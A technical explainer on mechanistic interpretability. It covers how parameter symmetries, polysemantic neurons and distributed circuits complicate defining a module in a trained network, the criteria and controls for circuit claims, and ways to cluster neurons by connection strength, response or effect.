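# How to define a functional module in a trained neural network and measure changes inside it

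## Why a network's weights are not sorted by function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody assigns weights to tasks in this process. A trained network may translate, add and close brackets, but it is stored as a list of numbers with no labels showing which ones are used for which task. A *module* is a part of a network that does one such task. Researchers often want to claim that they have found a module, or that further training changed one module and left the rest alone.

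The smallest working unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually plus a constant called the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs.

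Most language models are transformers, a layered design that works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the components of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds one list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores every pair of positions by how much one should draw on the other, then copies a mixture of information, weighted by those scores, to each position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), made of two weight matrices with a row of neurons between them, then processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the stream, so its content after any layer is the initial encoding of the tokens plus everything the components have written up to that point.

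*Parameter space* has one axis for each weight, and a whole network is a single point in it. A network with two weights is a point in a plane. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a small language model with 67 million parameters, which is a point in a space with 67 million axes. Training moves a network along a path through this space, and the obvious measure of how far it has moved is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. The axes also provide a ready-made way to divide the network into parts, either weight by weight or in larger blocks such as neurons and heads. This division need not match the network's functions, for three separate reasons.

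### Ablation and KL divergence

Researchers usually find out what a part of a network does by *ablation*, which means removing or shrinking the part and seeing what changes. They can ablate a neuron by setting its output weights to zero. If the network then fails to close brackets but does everything else as before, that is evidence that the neuron was used for closing brackets. This evidence applies only to the inputs tested.

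For a language model, "what changes" needs a number. The output is a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the standard comparison of two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. With P for the original distribution and Q for the distribution after the ablation,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens i. Suppose that the intact model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.9 and some other token 0.1, and that the ablated model gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric (with P and Q exchanged, the same example gives 0.51), so it is a distance only in a loose sense, and a reported value should come with its direction. Researchers usually average it over many inputs.

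KL divergence measures change in what the network does, whereas distance in parameter space measures change in the weights. The two can disagree badly.

### Many settings of the weights compute the same function

A *function-preserving change*, or symmetry, is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known ones. The simplest is permutation. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sum in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, each a different point in parameter space that computes the same function. "Neuron 7" therefore identifies a part of one particular network, and nothing makes a second training run from a different random start put the same role in the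 same position.

ReLU neurons have a continuous version of this freedom. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) equals α · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. For example, a neuron with one input x, input weight 2, output weight 3 and no bias contributes 3 · 2x = 6x when x is positive and zero when x is negative. Changing the input weight to 4 and the output weight to 1.5 gives the same results.

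| Input weight | Output weight | Output for positive x | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6x | 0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6x | 18.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the middle row, the input weight changes by 18 and the output weight by 2.7, a total distance of √(18² + 2.7²) ≈ 18.2, but the function stays the same. In the last row, changing a single weight by 3 removes the function. By distance alone, the change that preserves the function is about six times as large as the one that removes it. This discrepancy has no upper limit, since weights of 2,000 and 0.003 still give 6x.

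Whether such a rescaling is exact depends on the nonlinear function. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the cases for transformers. The rescaling is exact for MLPs with ReLU but not for those with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. In SwiGLU, a gated design common in recent models, it is exact for the two matrices on the ungated path.

An attention head's weights can change in even more ways without changing what it computes. The head multiplies the residual stream X by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to get "queries" and "keys", and its scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If we replace W_Q by W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K by W_K gᵀ, for any invertible matrix g, the product becomes W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ, which equals W_Q W_Kᵀ. The head then makes the same comparison in different internal coordinates, a change of basis. The matrices that determine what the head copies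 and where it writes the result have a similar freedom, and whole heads can be reordered just as neurons can. Many current models allow fewer changes to queries and keys because they encode word order by rotating both (rotary position embeddings). According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the only rotations of queries and keys allowed in these models are those within separate planes, while the copying side of the head can still be rotated freely.

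The residual stream has no fixed axes either. *ARO* (2026) describes how, in a transformer with a common form of normalisation (RMSNorm), one can rotate the stream's coordinates in every matrix that reads from or writes to it and leave the computation exactly unchanged. The architecture therefore gives no single coordinate a special role. The axes defined by MLP neurons are special because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Permutation and rescaling reorder and stretch these axes without mixing one neuron with another, so symmetry alone doesn't rule out an MLP neuron being a unit of function.

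Two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after one training step on the same example. The neuron computes 6x with weights of 2 and 3, or with weights of 20 and 0.3. Suppose that a training example with x = 1 calls for a lower output, and that the learning rate times the error signal is 0.01. Gradient descent then reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other. Weights of 2 and 3 become 1.97 and 2.98, and the neuron now computes 5.87x. Weights of 20 and 0.3 become 19.997 and 0.1, and it computes about 2x. Kim measured the effect in a language model of 123.8 million parameters by rescaling paired matrices at a checkpoint and resuming training. The loss at the restart barely changed, but the final perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 3.78 points worse.

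Rescaling weights can also change how a network's parts rank by importance, even when its function stays the same. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the query and key matrices of a sentiment classifier head by head, checked that every prediction stayed the same, and then removed 22 attention heads from each version according to the size of their gradients, a common proxy for importance. The two lists of removed heads differed in four places. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about chance on a two-way task. This was the largest difference among 14 such comparisons, and the rescaling was deliberate. In eight public models that Kim examined, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices, so ordinary training does not seem to produce imbalances like the tenfold one in the example above. However, standard compression tools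 routinely rescale and rotate weights, and a user who downloads a model may not know whether its weights were changed this way.

Other quantities computed from weights have the same weakness. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, analyse a one-neuron model like the one used here and show that a standard method for estimating a network's uncertainty gives different estimates for weights that make identical predictions. One cause is that the method uses the sum of squared weights, which is 13 for the pair 2 and 3 and about 400 for the pair 20 and 0.3. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, concludes that comparing ReLU weights directly is unreliable and proposes a distance that corrects for rescaling and reordering. Comparing the neurons' activity instead of the weights does not automatically help.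 Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, constructed small networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

### One neuron or weight serves several functions

Even with the coordinates fixed, a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. Ablating one would disturb several functions at once without isolating any of them.

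The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features or computations than it has neurons or dimensions, so several share the same ones. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. For example, suppose the features have values f₁ and f₂ that are never negative, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is present, a later neuron that computes ReLU(h) recovers f₁, and one that computes ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. If both are present, their values partly cancel, which is called interference. But if each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on only one input in 10,000, so the network saves a dimension with little error. Shi and colleagues note that as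 the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each.

In a wider layer, each feature is represented by a direction that spans many neurons, and these directions overlap. A weight leaving one of those neurons therefore carries part of every feature whose direction includes that neuron, so the weight can't be assigned to a single function.

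How much superposition occurs in large language models is less certain than the term's frequent use might suggest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts how toy networks showed that superposition occurs in at least some situations. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of it. Such neurons can also result from a simple rotation. If two neurons each represent one feature and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't overlap. The distinction matters in practice because the right choice of axes will separate those two features again, whereas no choice of axes can give each of three features in a plane its own axis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that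 single-purpose and polysemantic neurons can coexist in the same layer, so a neuron that looks like a unit of function may be one, but researchers have to test whether it is.

### One function extends over several neurons, heads or layers

Conversely, a single function may be spread across several neurons. The neuron that computes 6x can be split into two neurons that each have an input weight of 2 and have output weights of 1 and 2. Together they compute 2x + 4x, the same function as before, and ablating either one removes only part of it. Theiss and colleagues include such duplicates in their catalogue of symmetries, along with groups of neurons that cancel each other. For example, two neurons with input weight 2 and output weights 5 and −5 contribute nothing together, but removing either one shifts the output by 10x, so ablating one neuron at a time would mark both as important.

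Trained transformers offer less artificial cases. Barez and colleagues cite the induction circuit, which needs two attention heads to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the later head uses these records to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. The computations that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their model's attention layers also usually span several heads.

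A function may also be spread across several layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, so that no single neuron or layer holds it. They argue that a single direction in parameter space, combining many weights, still implements the fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that require the fact, and on all other inputs the weights could be set to zero along it without effect. This is a thought experiment, and whether large networks contain such directions has to be tested. It does show that modules can be defined without using neurons or heads as the units.

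Finding one part that contributes to a behavior also doesn't show that the behavior depends on that part alone. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but unidentified structures in other layers may also contribute.

A statement such as "training changed only the part that does X" therefore leaves open which neurons, weights or directions make up the module and what counts as doing X. It also leaves open how far the module has changed, since a move of 3 can destroy a function that a move of 18.2 leaves intact.

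## Stating what would count as a module and as a change inside it

A researcher can and should settle most of these questions before looking inside the network, because each answer affects the conclusion. The researcher should write down five things: the job, the kind of part, how much performance loss the test will tolerate, what replaces a removed part, and the level of detail at which the claim is meant to hold.

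*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives a worked example. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code while holding most weights at zero, then looked for the *circuit*, or set of connected parts, behind each of 20 tasks. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. The parts are nodes (individual neurons, attention-head channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream), joined by nonzero weights. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that does the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It freezes every other node at its average activation over the training text (*mean ablation*). For the quotation marks, 12 nodes and 9 connections were enough.

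A description of a module's job has to include the inputs on which it does that job. In another of these circuits, one attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. On the test examples, this is equivalent to counting how deeply a list is nested. On a very long list, the average shrinks, and the full model closes one bracket when it should close two. The claim that this circuit counts nesting depth is therefore true only for lists below a certain length.

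The choice of replacement value can decide the result by itself. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how language models label a sentence after seeing a few examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In one model, the study kept 67 identified attention heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of all other heads at the final position. When the replacement was each head's average over ordinary text, the score fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the identified heads did barely better than random heads or none. When the replacement came from another prompt with the same pair of labels, the difference was clear. Keeping a slightly larger set of 79 identified heads lost 0.47 of the score, while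 keeping a random set of about that size lost 0.98.

The tolerance should limit gains as well as losses. A still larger set of 189 heads scored higher than the intact model, because many of the discarded heads work against the label that appeared most recently in the input. A test that checks only for a drop in performance would accept this set, although the set no longer reproduces the model's behavior. The written plan should also include any adjustments made before scoring. For example, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the final outputs of each pruned circuit, and say they are unsure whether this is principled.

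The level of detail at which a module is defined matters because a group of heads can be needed even when each head alone is barely needed. Gao and Gao found about ninety "reader" heads that look up the matching label. Removing the most important one reduced performance by 0.09, while removing twenty together reduced it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads had almost no effect.

### Six criteria, each with a case that defeats it

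A part is *necessary* if the job fails without it. For subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is"), *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component as necessary if mean ablation brings the model's preference for the right verb close to zero. Any part that everything depends on, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, passes this test for every job a language model does. The test is also too easy for candidate circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares several methods of finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. The circuits differ clearly in how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, but the rest of the model performs uniformly badly whichever one is removed.

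A part is *sufficient* if it can do the job without the rest. Because "the rest" is hard to define for a single component, the agreement study instead swaps the component's activity between a singular and a plural sentence and checks whether the verb changes number to match. The two tests can disagree, so anyone claiming sufficiency should say which test they used.

A subset of weights may also be sufficient for a task only because the search created that ability. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for a subset of a model's weights that predicts the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, the best subset's predictions had a correlation of 0.987 with the true statistics. The same search reached 0.986 in a copy whose weights were random, except for the trained tables that encode and decode tokens. Those tables alone reached only 0.628, so most of the remaining ability came from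 selecting among untrained weights. The paper gives other evidence that its subsets matter in the trained model, but it does not claim that the full model makes such predictions internally. Running the same search on untrained weights therefore reveals when the search could have created the ability. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a different control, in which a candidate must beat a chosen fraction of randomly drawn circuits. That control would probably miss this case, since a subset found by optimisation should beat random draws even in an untrained network.

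A definition needs a criterion such as selectivity or size in addition to necessity and sufficiency, because the whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A part is *selective* if removing it harms performance on one job but not on the others. In a language model, the output weights for the closing-bracket token are perfectly selective for closing brackets, but they do not help determine when a bracket is due.

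Neuropsychologists have long relied on a stronger version, the *double dissociation*. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that when one brain lesion impairs speech production and spares comprehension, while another does the reverse, clinicians infer that the two areas are relatively independent. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites research showing that the same pattern can arise in distributed networks with no separable components. It can arise even in a network with two neurons, whose activities h₁ and h₂ are both 1. Suppose job 1 succeeds if 2h₁ + h₂ is at least 2, and job 2 succeeds if h₁ + 2h₂ is at least 2, so both neurons contribute to both jobs. Removing the first neuron leaves scores of 1 and 2, so only job 1 fails. Removing the second leaves scores of 2 and 1, so only job 2 fails.

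*Small* means having no parts that the job could do without. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to reproduce the model less faithfully, so a circuit's size means little without the allowed loss of faithfulness. A circuit can also be small because the test missed part of the mechanism. One of Gao and colleagues' jobs is to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in how the variable is initialized. *Activation patching* replaces a part's activity with its activity on the other prompt of the pair. The parts that carry the name have the same activity on both prompts, so they appear irrelevant. Patching gave good scores early on, but unlike mean ablation, it missed the step that copies the name to where the model uses it.

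A criterion is *unaffected by function-preserving changes* if it picks out the same part after changes such as reordering or rescaling neurons. "All of layer 3" meets this condition but does not identify what job the part does. Whether a criterion meets the condition also depends on which changes are considered. Reordering or rescaling the two cancelling neurons described earlier does not alter how important each appears when removed alone. Changing only their output weights from 5 and −5 to 50 and −50 also preserves the function, but makes each appear ten times as important.

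Finally, a researcher may require that the module be *found again* when training is repeated from a different random start. Gao and Gao made a related comparison across three models from three developers. In all three, heads with nothing to look up directed their attention to the first position in the prompt. This finding is robust, but it is weak evidence of what the models learned, because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing to look up. The steps of the labelling procedure also recurred, but the heads that carried them out varied. That result would meet a requirement for the same procedure but not one for the same heads.

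### When two tasks differ by one module

These criteria apply to part of one network, but a claim about change requires comparing two networks. The Selection Theorems project, which began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, proposed a definition for that case. The project was investigating why evolution and training sometimes produce modular systems. One theory is that modules appear when goals change in a modular way, and the group found that nobody had defined what makes a change in goals modular.

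Let L₁ and L₂ be the loss functions of two tasks. Under the project's definition, the change from one to the other is modular if there are parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂ and a single submodule S such that

- θ₁ does well on L₁ and θ₂ does well on L₂, and
- θ₁ and θ₂ agree on every parameter outside S.

The group provisionally took "does well" to mean reaching the lowest possible loss. Their standard example is a network that takes a grid of eight pixels as input. In the first task, it outputs whether a pattern is present on the left *and* on the right. In the second, it outputs whether a pattern is present on the left *or* on the right. Both tasks can use the same two pattern detectors, so only the part that combines their results has to differ.

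The definition requires only that two such networks exist among all possible settings, whether or not training would find them. In a 2005 experiment, networks evolved a separate detector for each side under alternating goals. The group's inexact replication did not reproduce this result, and its networks were as tangled under alternating goals as under a fixed one. So a modular difference between tasks is not evidence that a particular training run changed only one module.

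A commenter raised a more basic objection: networks usually have many more parameters than a task needs, so the change between any two tasks would count as modular. Suppose that a network has 1,000 parameters and that 100 of them suffice for either task. One network can solve the first task with those 100 and have zeros in the other 900, and a second network can solve the second task the same way. The two networks differ only in that block of 100, so the change counts as modular even if the tasks are unrelated, such as closing brackets and translating French. If the two solutions need different positions, the block grows to at most 200 parameters, and the change still counts as modular.

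The first of the commenter's two suggested repairs is to treat modularity as a matter of degree and count the parameters that have to change, with fewer meaning more modular. The commenter recognized that this would mostly measure how hard the easier task is. If one task needs 100 parameters and the other 10, the network can keep the first solution in place and add or remove the second by changing about ten parameters, plus a few to redirect the output. The count can be lower still if the network holds both solutions side by side, as a network of 1,000 parameters could with two 100-parameter solutions. If each solution delivers its result through one neuron, switching between any two such tasks changes only two output weights, whether or not the tasks have anything in common. The project member who replied agreed that this repair does not capture what the group cared about.

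The second repair is to discard irrelevant parameters before comparing. In the original example, the 900 idle parameters drop out and the remaining 100 all differ, so the unrelated tasks fail the test. Two tasks whose solutions share 60 of their 100 working parameters would still be 60% alike. The repair also handles the trick of placing two solutions side by side, because whichever solution is switched off drops out. The commenter still expected that a parameter could be technically relevant without doing anything useful, and the cancelling neurons show how. If the 900 spare weights form pairs of neurons that cancel each other, removing any one weight changes the output. A test that removes weights one at a time therefore keeps all 900, and the unrelated tasks are 90% alike again. Testing larger groups would expose the trick, but the number of groups doubles with every added parameter. *Bigram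 Subnetworks* makes the same point about any definition of relevance that considers every possible ablation.

The group thought this second repair was more promising but left it unresolved. In a reply, someone suggested measuring relevance by how much information a module shares with the output. A pair of neurons that cancel each other out would then count as irrelevant only if both were in the same module.

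### Measuring the information that parts exchange

That reply drew on separate work by the same group, which had concluded that no existing measure of modularity was satisfactory. The usual measures treat a network as a graph and look for groups of neurons with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. The group objected that there is no single justified way to turn a network into a graph, and that large weights may not carry any signal. Two connections can cancel each other out, and a neuron that never becomes active sends no signal however large its weights are. One such measure also ignores biases, which can determine whether a ReLU neuron fires. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) gives these objections some experimental support, since it found that networks with fairly high modularity in their wiring could have almost none in their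 function.

The group wanted to measure the information that passes between parts. The standard quantity is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(B:C) = Σ P(b, c) · log₂( P(b, c) / (P(b) · P(c)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values b and c. It is high whenever two parts receive similar inputs, even if neither affects the other. In a network that counts ducks and shadows in images, two entirely separate counters would share information because ducks cast shadows. Subtracting whatever both parts share with the network's input A removes too much. Every activation in the network is a fixed function of the input, so nothing is left.

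Their proposal is to intervene. Run the network on the training data, but force part B to take values drawn from its usual distribution regardless of the input, and record how part C responds. In the notation of causal inference, do(B = b) means setting B to b by force, and the exchanged information is

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) · P(c | do(B = b)) · log₂( P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ).

A coin-toss example shows what this achieves and where it fails. The input A is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and B copies it.

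| What C computes | Mutual information of B and C | After subtracting what A shares | With B set by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Copies A, ignores B | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Only the intervention distinguishes the first two rows. In the third row, A and B are always equal in normal operation, so P(C = 1) is zero. When B is set by force, they differ half the time, and the formula divides by zero. Taking P(c) from the forced runs instead gives 0 bits, even though changing B changes C on every input. A repaired formula would have to compare C's responses separately for each input before averaging.

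The group presented the formula as an intuition without a proof, and they were least sure about which values to force on B. They also did not know how to apply it to parts that span several layers and exchange information in both directions. A commenter objected that estimating distributions over many activations at once is hard. The reply was that the training data are the distribution of interest, so one can sort each activation into about ten ranges and count, without estimating an underlying distribution. Counting is reasonable for single neurons, but a part with 20 neurons has 10²⁰ possible combinations of ranges, so most combinations that occur will probably occur only once.

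The group suggested using the formula to measure modularity by dividing the network in two in every possible way, finding the division across which the least information flows, and comparing that minimum with the average. Twenty neurons can be divided in 524,287 ways, so in practice one would have to sample the divisions. The group later questioned whether modules should consist of neurons, since one neuron can serve several functions, and considered defining modules as sets of directions in activation space instead.

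## Grouping neurons into modules

One way to define a module is as a group of neurons. Researchers have grouped neurons that connect strongly to each other, respond to the same inputs, or affect the same outputs. An algorithm can form any of these groups without information about what functions the network performs, so researchers must test afterwards whether the groups have a function.

### Grouping by connection strength

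This is the graph approach to which the Selection Theorems group objected. Each neuron is a node, including the inputs and outputs, and each nonzero weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, used such graphs to look for modules in small image classifiers. They scored a division into groups X₁, …, X_k by its *normalized cut*:

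n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A cut of 0 means that no edges run between groups, and the highest possible value is k. Dividing the cut by k gives the average share of a group's volume that consists of outgoing edges. Dividing by volume discourages putting a neuron in a group by itself, because all of its edges would leave the group, which would then add 1 to the cut, the most any group can add.

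For example, take a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each input feeds its own hidden neuron with a weight of 4, and each hidden neuron feeds its own output with a weight of 4. A cross-link of weight 1 runs from the first input to the second hidden neuron. If each input-hidden-output chain is a group, only the cross-link runs between groups. The first chain's volume is 5 + 8 + 4 = 17, and the second's is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. The normalized cut is 1/17 + 1/17 = 2/17, or about 0.12.

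A network with a thousand neurons can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so researchers use an approximate method called *spectral clustering*. It gives each neuron i a number fᵢ, chosen so that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. To do this, it makes the sum of Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all edges small compared with the sum of dᵢfᵢ² over all neurons, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j, and dᵢ is the total strength of the edges at i. The solutions are eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where D is the diagonal matrix of the totals dᵢ. The best solution gives every neuron the same number, so it cannot separate them by itself, and the information about groups comes from the next solutions. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as each neuron's coordinates, and groups nearby points into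 k clusters.

The table lists the second eigenvector for the two chains, scaled so that the first output has the value 1. The right-hand column shows the values after multiplying the second hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10.

| Neuron | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First hidden neuron | 0.90 | 0.77 |
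| First input | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Second hidden neuron | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Second input | −0.89 | −0.16 |
| Second output | −0.89 | −0.16 |

With the original weights, a wide gap separates the two chains, and the algorithm groups them correctly. The rescaling preserves the function, but the cross-link now has a strength of 10 and the chains have volumes of 26 and 90.8. The cut between the chains rises to 10/26 + 10/90.8, or about 0.49. The first input is now closer to the second chain than to its own, so the algorithm moves it there. One group now contains the first hidden neuron and first output, and the other contains everything else. The cut between these groups is 4/12 + 4/104.8, or about 0.37, the lowest of any division into two groups. The rescaling therefore changes both which neurons make up the module and how modular the network appears. Rescaling by the same factor in the opposite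 direction would lower the cut between the chains to 0.007.

Filan and colleagues correctly note that multiplying every weight in the network by the same number leaves the normalized cut unchanged. Rescaling a single neuron can still change it, however. One fix is to first rescale each hidden neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same root-sum-of-squares. Both versions of the example then have the same weights and a cut of about 0.12. This fix handles only one symmetry, though, and cancelling neurons would still look strongly connected. The distortion may be modest for networks fresh from ordinary training, if they are as nearly balanced as the public language models that Kim examined.

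*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) superseded the 2020 paper, but the earlier paper's controls are still worth copying. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They trained half the networks with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They then pruned 90% of the weights and used spectral clustering to divide each network's neurons into four groups. To test whether a network was more clustered than expected from its sparsity and the sizes of its weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled version.

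| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower cut than all 320 shuffles | Mean cut | Mean cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Digits | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Animals and vehicles | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Animals and vehicles | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

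Most of these differences are statistically clear but small. With four groups, a cut of 2.00 means outgoing edges make up half of the average group's volume, and even a cut of 1.73 means 43%. Networks with random starting weights had cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, or about 60%. The researchers describe the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were less clustered than every one of their shuffles.

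The researchers also tested whether gradient descent creates clusters regardless of what a network learns. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, too many for the networks to memorize. Before pruning, the networks' cuts were about the same as with random starting weights, and after pruning they matched those of their shuffled versions. Training for 1,000 epochs instead of 20 gave ambiguous results, with a few networks below all their shuffled versions. When the researchers used only 3,000 random images, the networks without dropout memorized the labels. After pruning, all ten had lower cuts than their shuffled versions, with a mean of 1.88, the same as for the clothing images. So the clusters appeared when a pruned network had learned something. But random labels contain no subtasks to divide among modules, so a low cut is poor evidence that each group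 handles a subtask.

Another control shuffled only the nonzero weights, preserving the pattern of connections left by pruning. The resulting networks had lower cuts than fully shuffled networks but higher cuts than the trained ones, so both the pattern of connections and the sizes of the remaining weights contributed to the clustering.

### Grouping by responses and by effects

Weights are only an indirect guide to what neurons do. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) instead measured the neurons' behavior, using two measures of whether neurons respond alike and two of whether they have similar effects. In the table, h is a neuron's activity, x an input value, y an output value and L the loss. Each average is over the test images, and each measure takes the absolute value of the result.

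| Neurons i and j are similar if | Measure |
|---|---|
| they vary together across inputs | average of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) |
| the same small changes to the input move both | average of Σ (∂hᵢ/∂x)(∂hⱼ/∂x) over input values |
| they push the same outputs | average of Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ) over outputs |
| the effect of one on the loss depends on the other | average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity of i and j by the square root of the product of their self-similarities. That makes eight measures in all. The researchers normalized the measures to stop a few highly variable neurons from dominating the results, but normalization also solves the rescaling problem. If a ReLU neuron's activity is multiplied by 10, its covariance with other neurons grows tenfold and its covariance with itself a hundredfold, so the normalized value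 stays the same. The scaling also cancels for the other three measures. But the groups now depend on a choice of data, which the normalized cut does not require.

To turn similarities into groups, the researchers set each neuron's similarity with itself to zero and scaled the remaining table so that its entries Sᵢⱼ add up to 1. They then looked for the division with the highest value of

Q = Σ (Sᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ),

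where the sum covers all pairs in the same group and sᵢ is the total of row i. The product sᵢsⱼ is the similarity that one would expect if each neuron's total were spread among the others by chance. The search chooses the number of groups itself.

Response groups and effect groups can be completely different, even in a tiny network. Suppose a network receives two independent, nonnegative numbers x₁ and x₂ with equal variance, and outputs their sum and their difference. Hidden neurons a and b copy x₁, and c and d copy x₂. One output adds a and c, and the other subtracts d from b. The response groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, because the neurons in each pair are always equal. The effect groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, because each pair determines one output. Q computed from response covariance is 0.5 for the response groups and −0.5 for the effect groups. Connection strength favors neither grouping.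 The network's eight edges form a ring, and four ways of halving it tie for the lowest normalized cut, at 0.5. Two of them keep the response groups together, and the other two keep the effect groups together. Someone looking for the module that "handles x₁" should choose a and b, and someone looking for the one that "computes the sum" should choose a and c.

Lange and colleagues found a similar disagreement in trained networks. They trained 270 digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, using different kinds and strengths of regularization (constraints that discourage overfitting). After discarding 21 inaccurate networks, they compared the groups that the eight measures produced within each layer of each network. The response measures usually agreed well with each other, and so did the effect measures, but the response measures agreed little with the effect measures. They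 had expected all eight to be broadly consistent.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the effect measures was already present in these networks, so that agreement can't be evidence of modules formed by learning. Agreement among the response measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between the two families of measures. All of these networks classified digits, a task that the researchers acknowledge may have no meaningful modular solution. Groups based on effects and groups based on responses might match better in a network whose inputs and outputs divide into corresponding parts.

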